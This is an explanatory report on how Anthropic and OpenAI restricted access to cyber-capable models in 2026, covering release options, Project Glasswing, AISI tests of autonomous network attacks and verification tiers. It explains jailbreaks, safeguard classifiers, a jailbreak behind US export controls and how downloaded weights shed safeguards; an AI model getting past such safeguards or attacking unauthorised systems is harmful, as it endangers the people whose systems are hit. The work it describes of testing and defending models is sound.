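# Restricting access to a frontier AI model on safety grounds: cyber capability, general release and jailbreaks

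## What does restricting a model mean?

The strongest AI models now write software well enough that companies give them jobs that would take a team of programmers weeks. The same skill lets them break into software, because understanding how a large program works also makes it possible to see where it fails. A company with such a model has to decide who may use it and for what. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, gave Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, only to a selected group of organisations. Two months later it began selling a successor to the general public with its hacking skills blocked. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent that spring building a scheme that checks customers' identities before loosening the limits on their use of its models.

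A frontier model is a model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, and a frontier lab is a company that trains such models. The model is a very large set of numbers called weights, which are the settings it learns in training (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Customers of a frontier lab rarely have a copy of the weights. They type into a website or an app, or their own programs send requests through an API (application programming interface, a fixed way for one program to call on another). The model runs on the servers of the lab or of a cloud company that works with it, and the answer comes back over the internet. Anthropic charged $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output for Claude Fable 5, the successor that went on sale in June. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

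A lab can restrict a model only because every request goes through machines that the lab or its partners control. The lab can inspect a request, refuse it, pass it to a weaker model or close the account behind it. With Fable 5, Anthropic also began keeping all traffic for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many separate requests.

### Vulnerabilities, patches and exploits

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone break its security. Suppose a program sets aside room for a hundred characters of a user's name but never checks how many characters arrive. The missing check is the vulnerability. A patch is a correction to the software, in this case a new version that does the check. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses the flaw to break in or do damage, such as an overlong name whose extra characters run as commands.

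An attacker who knows of a vulnerability still has to write code that exploits it. Some security experts play down the flaws that AI tools find, saying that many are neither new nor easy to exploit, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. But writing exploits is getting faster. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that in Anthropic's own testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed vulnerability in the kernel, or core, of Windows. This result covers one flaw and comes from the company that sells the model, but it shows why disclosed flaws are still a danger. A patch protects only the machines it is installed on, and owners who are slow to update have less time if an attacker can write a working exploit within an hour.

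Finding vulnerabilities is dual use, meaning useful for both defence and attack. Defenders and attackers both have to find a flaw before they can patch or exploit it, so they do much of the same work and would make many of the same requests to a model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes defence as finding and fixing flaws faster than attackers can exploit them.

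Coding models became a security concern as they grew more autonomous. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes the change from models that could complete a few lines in a code editor to models that can work alone for hours or even days. Working alone for that long is useful to an attacker because a real attack is a long job that involves examining the target, finding a way in, and then moving from one machine to the next. Anthropic calls it "agentic hacking" when a model carries out several of these stages. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview made large gains in reasoning, coding and cybersecurity all at once, so its useful and dangerous skills rose together.

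### The range of release options

The tightest option is internal use only, which limits access to the lab's own staff. Anthropic restricted some of its models this way in the autumn of 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve the systems that catch misuse. He also wrote that it had limited internal use of a frontier model while testing continued. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes both statements but conflates them with a different delay that Amodei announced in the same essay. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the six-week delay applies to pretraining, the initial training stage, of a model that Anthropic has yet to build.

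With a closed list, the lab chooses which outsiders can use the model. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, an initiative with Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and others. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported that members would use the model to look for vulnerabilities in their own products. Axios reported that about 40 organisations had access.

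A lab can instead invite applications and check each applicant. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, lets users do more with the model as they prove more about their identity and purpose. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), dated 14 April, said the company was scaling the programme up to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tier could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant of GPT-5.4 that refuses less security work. The first users of that variant, though, were vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, so in its opening weeks the scheme was closer to a closed list than those numbers suggest. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, on 7 May, again as a limited preview, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

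General release with safeguards means any customer can use the model, but the lab blocks some of its capabilities. Anthropic released Fable 5 this way. When a request touches on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model), an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

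Open-weight release is the least restrictive option. The lab publishes the model's weights, so anyone can download them, run the model on their own computers and alter it with further training. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with two comparatively small models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.

The phrase "open-market release" can mean either general release or open-weight release, and the two are often confused even though only open-weight release is irreversible. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for every customer three days after its general release, but it could not have switched off copies of the weights that people had downloaded. The systems that screen requests run alongside the model on the lab's servers, and someone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Refusals that the model learned in training are part of the weights, but the new owner can train them away.

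A lab can end a customer's access but cannot undo its effects. An exploit obtained through the model still works after the lab closes the account, and a rival keeps any answers it has collected to train its own model. A thief who copied the weights would have the model permanently, just like someone who downloaded an openly released one, which is one reason labs put so much effort into guarding them. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) cites the security of the weights as one of Amodei's two reasons for the delay. The other is the quality of the model's alignment (roughly, how well its behaviour fits human intentions and values).

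In practice, labs mix these options, restricting a model by who can use it, what it will do, or both. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone with the full set of safeguards and gave the Glasswing partners Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. It also planned to give selected biology researchers access with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards still on. Calling Mythos 5 "the unrestricted version" is therefore misleading, because customers get specific safeguards removed for specific work.

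### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Safeguards are the measures a lab takes against misuse: training the model to refuse harmful requests, checking who has access, monitoring how they use it, and running classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that inspect requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful. No classifier is perfect, so a lab that wants to block more harmful requests has to accept more false positives, which are harmless requests that the classifier blocks.

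A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour and so gives an attacker far more. A headline about a "jailbroken" model can refer to either.

### Chronology

- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and withholds it from general release.
- 14 April 2026: OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber for verified users.
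- 9 June 2026: Anthropic puts Claude Fable 5 on general release and gives Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners.
- 12 June to 1 July 2026: Anthropic suspends both models after US export controls over a reported jailbreak, then brings them back with new safeguards.
- 9 November 2026: Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 to all users and Mythos 5.2 to organisations that pass verification.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei announces a delay of at least six weeks to the training of Anthropic's next frontier model.

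Anthropic's own position had changed considerably by November. In April it chose the users of its strongest cyber model from a short list. By the autumn, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos through standing verification programmes. This is much closer to OpenAI's approach. Anthropic had signalled a move of this kind from the start. In its April statement, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, the company ruled out general release for Mythos Preview but said its eventual goal was to deploy models of that class safely "at scale".

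### Three senses of "can"

People who argue about whether a lab can restrict its best model on safety grounds often mean different things by "can".

Whether a lab can restrict a model may be a question of permission. A company is ordinarily free to choose what it sells and to whom, but a government can also impose restrictions, as the US did in June. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) attributes the US export controls, which were tighter than the restrictions the lab had chosen, to a jailbreak technique. Anthropic also said that it would widen access to Mythos 5 "in consultation with the US government". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. A voluntary restriction lasts only as long as the company chooses to keep it, whereas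 the company may not be free to lift one that a law or an agency requires.

Restricting a model may also mean that the restriction works, so people outside the permitted group do not get the blocked ability. The best-known way for this to fail is a jailbreak, but an approved user might also share access, or someone might steal the weights. A restriction can be partly effective, so one successful jailbreak doesn't show that it has failed completely. Anthropic concedes that preventing universal jailbreaks altogether is probably impossible. Its stated aim is to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. Whether it meets that aim depends on how long a bypass takes, how much it unlocks and whether the lab notices.

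The remaining sense is whether the restriction reduces harm. That depends on uplift, which is what a model adds to an attacker's ability beyond the tools already available. Even a perfect barrier might achieve little if a rival sells a comparable model with weaker safeguards or publishes the weights of one, because an attacker whom Anthropic turns away could use that model instead. A leaky barrier can still do some good if it holds off less skilled attackers or delays everyone for a few months while defenders patch. Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, accepted the April decision because the risks seemed credible and the extra time for trusted teams seemed a fair trade.

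Any such gain has to be weighed against the effect on defenders, because a block that stops an attacker can also stop a defender who asks the same question and isn't on the list. Harm is the hardest of the three to get evidence on. Laws, orders and contracts provide evidence of permission, and outside testers can attack a safeguard and report how long it lasted. Measuring the harm a restriction prevented would require knowing what attackers would have done with the model if the lab had simply sold it. That can only be inferred from what defenders fixed in the meantime and what attackers managed with other tools.

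## Why withhold a model that is good at hacking?

The case for keeping Mythos Preview off the market in April 2026 was mostly about timing. Anthropic expected attackers to get a model like it before long and wanted defenders to have one first. Set out as premises, the argument goes like this:

1. The model gives attackers real uplift.
2. Attackers have no equal substitute yet.
3. Defenders who get the model first can use it to find and fix flaws.
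4. The fixing happens fast enough to matter.

The evidence gets weaker further down the list. The argument also assumes that a milder measure would not have worked, since a lab that could reliably block the hacking could sell the model's other capabilities. Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing*, an update from 22 May 2026, that no developer, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

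### What Mythos Preview could do

The best outside evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

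Those challenges test one skill at a time, so AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of its 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

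The simulated network was an easier target than most real ones. It had no defenders watching it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also told the model to attack and gave it a way into the network. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview, once inside, could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

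A month later AISI tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, where the earlier version had failed every time. Most of this apparent rapid progress probably came from AISI having first been given a weaker version. The research group Epoch AI explains in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Glasswing partners had been using the stronger version since 7 April. AISI's first results therefore understated the capabilities of the model Anthropic was withholding.

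Anthropic (2026) made broader claims in the system card, a long report on the model's capabilities and safety tests, describing a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. According to *Section 3*, hugobowne's summary of the card's cyber chapter, the model came close to the maximum score on nearly every existing cybersecurity benchmark. It could also find zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that the software's makers don't know about) and write working exploits for them with little human steering. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Launches Project Glasswing to Use AI to Find and Fix Critical* lists, among the flaws the model found, a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the flaw, which the maintainers have since patched.

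Epoch AI distinguishes finding a flaw from writing an exploit for it, two abilities that these examples combine. It merged about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Those intervals overlap, so Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain than its improvement over older models. Epoch AI thought the evidence for a big advance in finding flaws was unclear.

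### Could attackers have used something else?

The security startup AISLE argues that much smaller models can do a good part of this work. According to Epoch AI, AISLE claims that even some small open models recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, noted in June that AISLE had also found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it.

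Anthropic's earlier results support the same conclusion. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity. The report came out in March, a month before Anthropic declared Mythos Preview too dangerous to sell.

Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, a data-transfer tool whose code is among the most heavily audited in the world. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools he already had. Those tools had already checked the code, so there may have been little left to find, but that supports AISLE's point that earlier models were already good at finding vulnerabilities.

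Still, recognising a flaw in code that someone else has singled out is much easier than searching a large program for it. The clearest jump in ability was in writing working exploits, which an attacker needs. This also helps with the search, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. With a weaker model, an attacker would have had more suspected flaws to sift through and fewer working attacks.

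Some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks and that its launch caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI replied that several of those comparisons used the early version of Mythos Preview, or benchmarks on which both models were near the maximum score. It can therefore still be argued that Mythos Preview was ahead, though probably not by long. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI estimated in February that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and that both models beat that pace. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

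### What defenders found

By 22 May, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

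Outsiders can't check most of the 10,000 flaws. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German technology site KIberblick, points out that partners look for flaws in their own products and often patch them quietly. Anthropic has not published how many of those flaws the partners have fixed. The public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) provides some indirect confirmation. Epoch AI counted the entries rated high or critical for 21 large organisations and found them 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above in May.

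Defenders did find and fix flaws with early access to Mythos Preview, but it isn't clear how many of those fixes depended on the model, because spending rose at the same time. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using it, and an older model with the same funding might have found many of the same flaws. This is quite plausible given that, according to Anthropic's update, business customers using Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with a new scanning product.

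### Why fixing is the slow part

Anthropic separately used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. This work is public, so it best shows what happens after the model flags a flaw. Someone has to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is, check that nobody has already fixed it and write a report. The maintainers then have to design and release a patch. By convention, the finder keeps the details secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch comes out if that happens sooner.

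In Anthropic's May figures, the number of flaws falls at every stage from discovery to patching. The model rated 6,202 of its findings in open-source software as high or critical severity. People had checked 1,752 of these, and judged 1,587 to be real and 1,094 to be high or critical. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

The totals for all severities come from Anthropic's public dashboard. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the early counts of reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) gives the latest counts. The November figures cover findings by all Claude models.

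| Open-source findings, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number in May: most reports were still within the 90 days, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and the people who do this work were already overloaded. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

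The first of those reasons no longer applies, because the 90 days for everything reported by 22 May ran out in August. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 early reports, about 60% of those reports would still have no known patch. Some were presumably false alarms that never needed one, because Anthropic had passed on 1,129 bugs unchecked, at maintainers' request. But the number of reported flaws without a known patch grew from about 1,500 in May to nearly 4,500 in November.

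Part of the queue is at Anthropic. By November its outside security firms had checked 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 of those had gone to maintainers. Anthropic says many of the rest had not been sent because of limited capacity.

These delays also give attackers an opportunity. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an article by Anil Madhavapeddy, who argues that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. Open-source projects do much of their work in public, so keeping a flaw secret until the fix is ready protects them less than it used to.

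The claim that flaws get fixed fast enough is therefore better supported for companies that own their code. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release. For open-source software, the first seven months mostly produced a long list of unaddressed flaws.

### Was it marketing?

Patrick Garrity, a vulnerability researcher at VulnCheck, has tracked Glasswing since April and wondered early on whether it was an "overhyped marketing campaign". His latest count, in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), is 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. Attackers had exploited only two of them. He also wrote that just 217 of nearly 38,000 findings had been fixed.

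Garrity's figure of 217 understates how many flaws have been patched. KIberblick checked it against the dashboard and found that he had counted only flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, whereas the dashboard lists 629 with a released patch. Dividing by all 38,000 findings also makes the patched share look too low, because nobody has yet reported tens of thousands of them to a maintainer. It is hard to tell why only two of the flaws were exploited. The rest could have been of little use to attackers, or defenders could have patched the useful ones in time, which was the purpose of Glasswing.

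His criticism of quality is harder to answer. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Stenberg received 45 reports about curl from Anthropic and had analysed 34 by early November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and six were real but minor. Anthropic's dashboard gives a true-positive rate of 94.2%, but that covers only the roughly one-sixth of findings that outside firms reviewed, and it includes bugs that were already reported or that maintainers don't intend to fix. Claude also seems to overrate severity. KIberblick cites an analysis, quoted by VulnCheck, in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

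In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz believed Anthropic in April, reasoning that the biggest technology and security companies were cooperating and that a false claim would quickly backfire. This is reasonable, but the partners were also getting credits and good publicity. AISI's tests are stronger evidence, because a government laboratory has no product to sell. Epoch AI also concluded that the capabilities were more than hype.

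Anthropic surely benefited from the attention, though its warning could still be true. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how, by September, both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted to look valuable to investors and safe to governments. That month OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability and that only trusted testers would get access to its strongest hacking skills at first. OpenAI's decision is weak support for Anthropic's because both companies had the same commercial motive.

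### Was it a shortage of computers?

A related suspicion is that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve Mythos Preview to everyone, or that the model cost too much to run, and that the company cited safety because it sounded better. The timing gives this some support. On 2 June, Anthropic said in its announcement of the Glasswing expansion that it had yet to develop the safeguards a general release would need, but it put Fable 5 on sale one week later.

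But capacity is a poor explanation for the form that release took. A company short of computing capacity has a reason to limit how much customers use a model, and it can do that with usage caps or a higher price. It has no particular reason to block questions about hacking, and sending them to a cheaper model saves little when so few sessions are affected. In April, though, capacity and safety may both have played a part.

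### Who gains from a head start?

Restricting a model to chosen partners may also help large companies more than the volunteers whose code those companies depend on. Garrity makes a similar argument, saying that Glasswing moved the work of checking reports onto the maintainers it had promised to help. Ulises Gascón, who works on security for open-source JavaScript projects, describes the strain on the unpaid volunteers who do most of that work in *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026). The OpenJS Foundation team that assigns CVE numbers stopped all security operations for almost three weeks from 17 September to give people a rest, but still published a record 34 CVEs that month.

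Money widens the gap, because a bank can outspend attackers more easily than a volunteer can. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept getting further into the simulated network as testers spent more on running it. The writer Drew Breunig, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, concluded that defenders will have to outspend attackers in the search for exploits.

Anthropic has responded mainly with funding and tools. By August it had given $4 million to open-source security organisations and set up a fund with $35 million in Claude credits, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. In October it added a scanner that maintainers can request for their own projects. These measures should help with finding flaws and drafting patches, but they do less about the existing bottleneck, the shortage of people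 who understand a project well enough to approve a change to it.

General release would not clearly have been better for volunteers. They could have run the model themselves, but so could attackers and people who submit bug reports without checking them.

### The GPT-2 precedent

OpenAI had withheld a model once before. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but published only a much smaller version. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked at OpenAI then and co-wrote the GPT-2 paper. OpenAI released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November 2019. By then two graduate students had published their own replica, and OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics have since cited GPT-2 as an example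 of a lab raising a false alarm.

In 2019 OpenAI could show that GPT-2 wrote convincing text, but could only guess how people might misuse the model. The evidence on Mythos Preview in 2026 includes patched flaws with CVE numbers and a government test in which the model took over a simulated network. Delaying its release also had a clearer use, because maintainers can patch programs in the months before attackers get a similar model, while OpenAI had no comparable way to protect people who might believe a fake news story.

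### Withholding a finding instead of a model

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The labs told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They did not name the algorithms, and they are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

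Members of the public cannot check this the way Garrity checked Glasswing, so outside confirmation has to come from governments. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid and said it concerns algorithms now in use. He also said that there was no immediate threat and that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

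Anthropic doesn't keep all such results secret. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes attacks that Mythos Preview helped to find on a proposed digital signature scheme and a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The company seems to keep results secret when they concern algorithms that people rely on, as the December findings do.

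The argument for secrecy resembles the argument for withholding Mythos Preview, but the fix takes much longer. A weakness in the mathematics can't be patched, so organisations have to replace the algorithm, in this case with post-quantum cryptography, newer standards that rest on different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Britain's timetable gives its highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. Whitehouse said about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, so the rest depends on secrecy, possibly for years.

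The head start from withholding a model may not last long. Two labs independently found weaknesses within months of each other, and a third could do the same, especially now that everyone knows there are weaknesses to find. The companies acknowledge that American labs are not the only ones doing such research. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, but these don't affect models that others train.

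## Who gets the less restricted version, and how are they checked?

Anthropic itself picked the first users of Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026 it named eleven partners, ten of them large American companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorganChase. The eleventh was the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model on open-source code as well as their own, and for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

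Security professionals who weren't on the list had to wait. Anthropic promised them a Cyber Verification Program that they could apply to if the company's safeguards blocked their legitimate work. OpenAI had started in February by checking the identities of individuals who applied, and it criticised the idea of a list. The two companies' schemes have since become much more alike.

### How Anthropic widened access

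On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more Glasswing members in more than 15 countries. They included operators of power, water, healthcare and communications systems, which the first group had mostly lacked. 9to5Mac (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Samsung and NATO were among the new members and that the total would be around 200.

Anthropic chose organisations by how much damage an attack on their code could do. For most of the new members, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many were vendors whose software other organisations rely on, so one patch could protect a large number of users. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The criterion makes sense for a scarce resource, but it doesn't measure how badly an organisation needs help. A regional hospital with 50,000 patients would rank low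 even if its security were terrible.

Ten days later, the US export controls cut off everyone's access. *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) reported on 27 June that Anthropic was restoring access for select organisations with the government's permission. In August, Anthropic described further additions to Glasswing as a collaboration with the US government.

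Anthropic had already said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. No company can hand-pick that many, so Anthropic developed two other routes. One was the Cyber Verification Program, which gave applicants with a legitimate defensive purpose fewer blocks on dual-use work. The program was then free and covered only the Opus and Sonnet models.

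The other route gives customers the model's output without letting them prompt it directly. Since 21 August, companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to run Mythos 5 through Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code. It returns each suspected flaw with a severity rating, a confidence rating and a suggested fix, and a person has to approve every patch. Anthropic argued that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to a model and can try to steer it. Someone who only receives a patch or an alert has much less opportunity to do that. A list of unpatched flaws in somebody else's program would still be valuable to an attacker, so the arrangement depends on customers scanning only code they own.

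### What Anthropic asks for now

Anthropic merged Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program into one scheme with three tiers, all of which include Mythos (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 6 October 2026). Glasswing partners move into the highest tier. They counted at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal (*Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams*, 2026).

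The rules below come from Anthropic's support page *Cyber Verification Program*. A red team is a group that simulates attacks on an organisation to test its defences.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work unlocked | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
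| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual who wants Defense Access needs a paid plan, must show a government-issued photo ID and describe the work, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number. It must also state that its staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys at least every seven days. An API key is a secret string that a customer's program sends to identify itself, so anyone who steals one can pose as the customer until it expires. From 15 December Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys and will require a login method that resists phishing, which means tricking people into entering their credentials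 on a fake page.

Red Team Access requires more evidence. A company's own red team can submit a recognised security certificate, the cybersecurity section of the company's annual report, or proof that the company has paid outsiders for bug reports for at least a year. The team must also name its leader, document its skills and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. The organisation must run background checks on its staff and control the devices they use. For Specialized Access, an applicant must show that it has permission to test critical systems and list the work it can't do in the tier below. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government.

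Even the highest tier has limits. Anthropic still prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage, among other things, and the safeguards in other fields such as biology stay on. Anthropic also warns that members may still run into blocks on permitted work. It keeps members' data by default to look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. The French trade publication LeMagIT, in *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), says specialists accept closer surveillance in exchange for models without their filters, which overstates how much Anthropic removes.

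These checks are better at establishing who someone is than what they will do. A qualified penetration tester with a clean record can still attack a company that never agreed to be tested. Anthropic takes the applicant's word on several of the security requirements, but it enforces some requirements in software. For example, if an organisation exceeds its number of approved users, all of its workspaces lose the extra access until it is back under the limit.

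### OpenAI's route

When Trusted Access for Cyber began in February, individuals could go through an automated identity check so that fewer of their security requests were refused. A limited set of organisations got more permissive models. In April OpenAI added tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, which can examine compiled software (the form that computers run) for flaws or malware without the original source code. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) introduced the first organisations, which ranged from open-source security teams to very large companies.

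OpenAI illustrated the levels in May with an already public flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for it and offered safer ways to check for the flaw. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on, but refused to attack a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to do that too. OpenAI said it had mainly trained this first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse less and didn't intend it to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5. So approved users mostly got permission to use skills the general model already had, much as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

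The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of cybersecurity products. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported in August that OpenAI had introduced two tiers, Blue and Red, and a model called GPT-5.6-Cyber. Daybreak Blue is for common defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response, and individuals can apply. Daybreak Red covers authorised attack testing and is for organisations only, although OpenAI says a few individuals may have it as an exception. Red-tier organisations need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced on 5 November.

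Individuals may find the login the most demanding part. OpenAI requires them to be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a hardware security key, a small physical device. Someone who steals a member's password therefore can't log in with it alone. OpenAI says a passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count, because the secret has to stay on a device it can't be copied from. Existing members had until 1 October to comply.

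OpenAI said in September that thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, well above the hundreds of teams it had planned for in April. That made Daybreak about ten times the size Glasswing was in June. But OpenAI's figure includes Daybreak Blue, whose users get far less access than Glasswing members got, so the gap in access to the most sensitive capabilities is probably much smaller.

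### A short list or broad verification?

OpenAI objects to the short list partly on grounds of fairness and partly because of the limits on what a lab can know. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters in April that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios. OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves". It wanted clear criteria and automated checks to replace case-by-case decisions. A lab doesn't know which small company maintains an obscure component that many hospitals use, and an open application process at least lets that company come forward.

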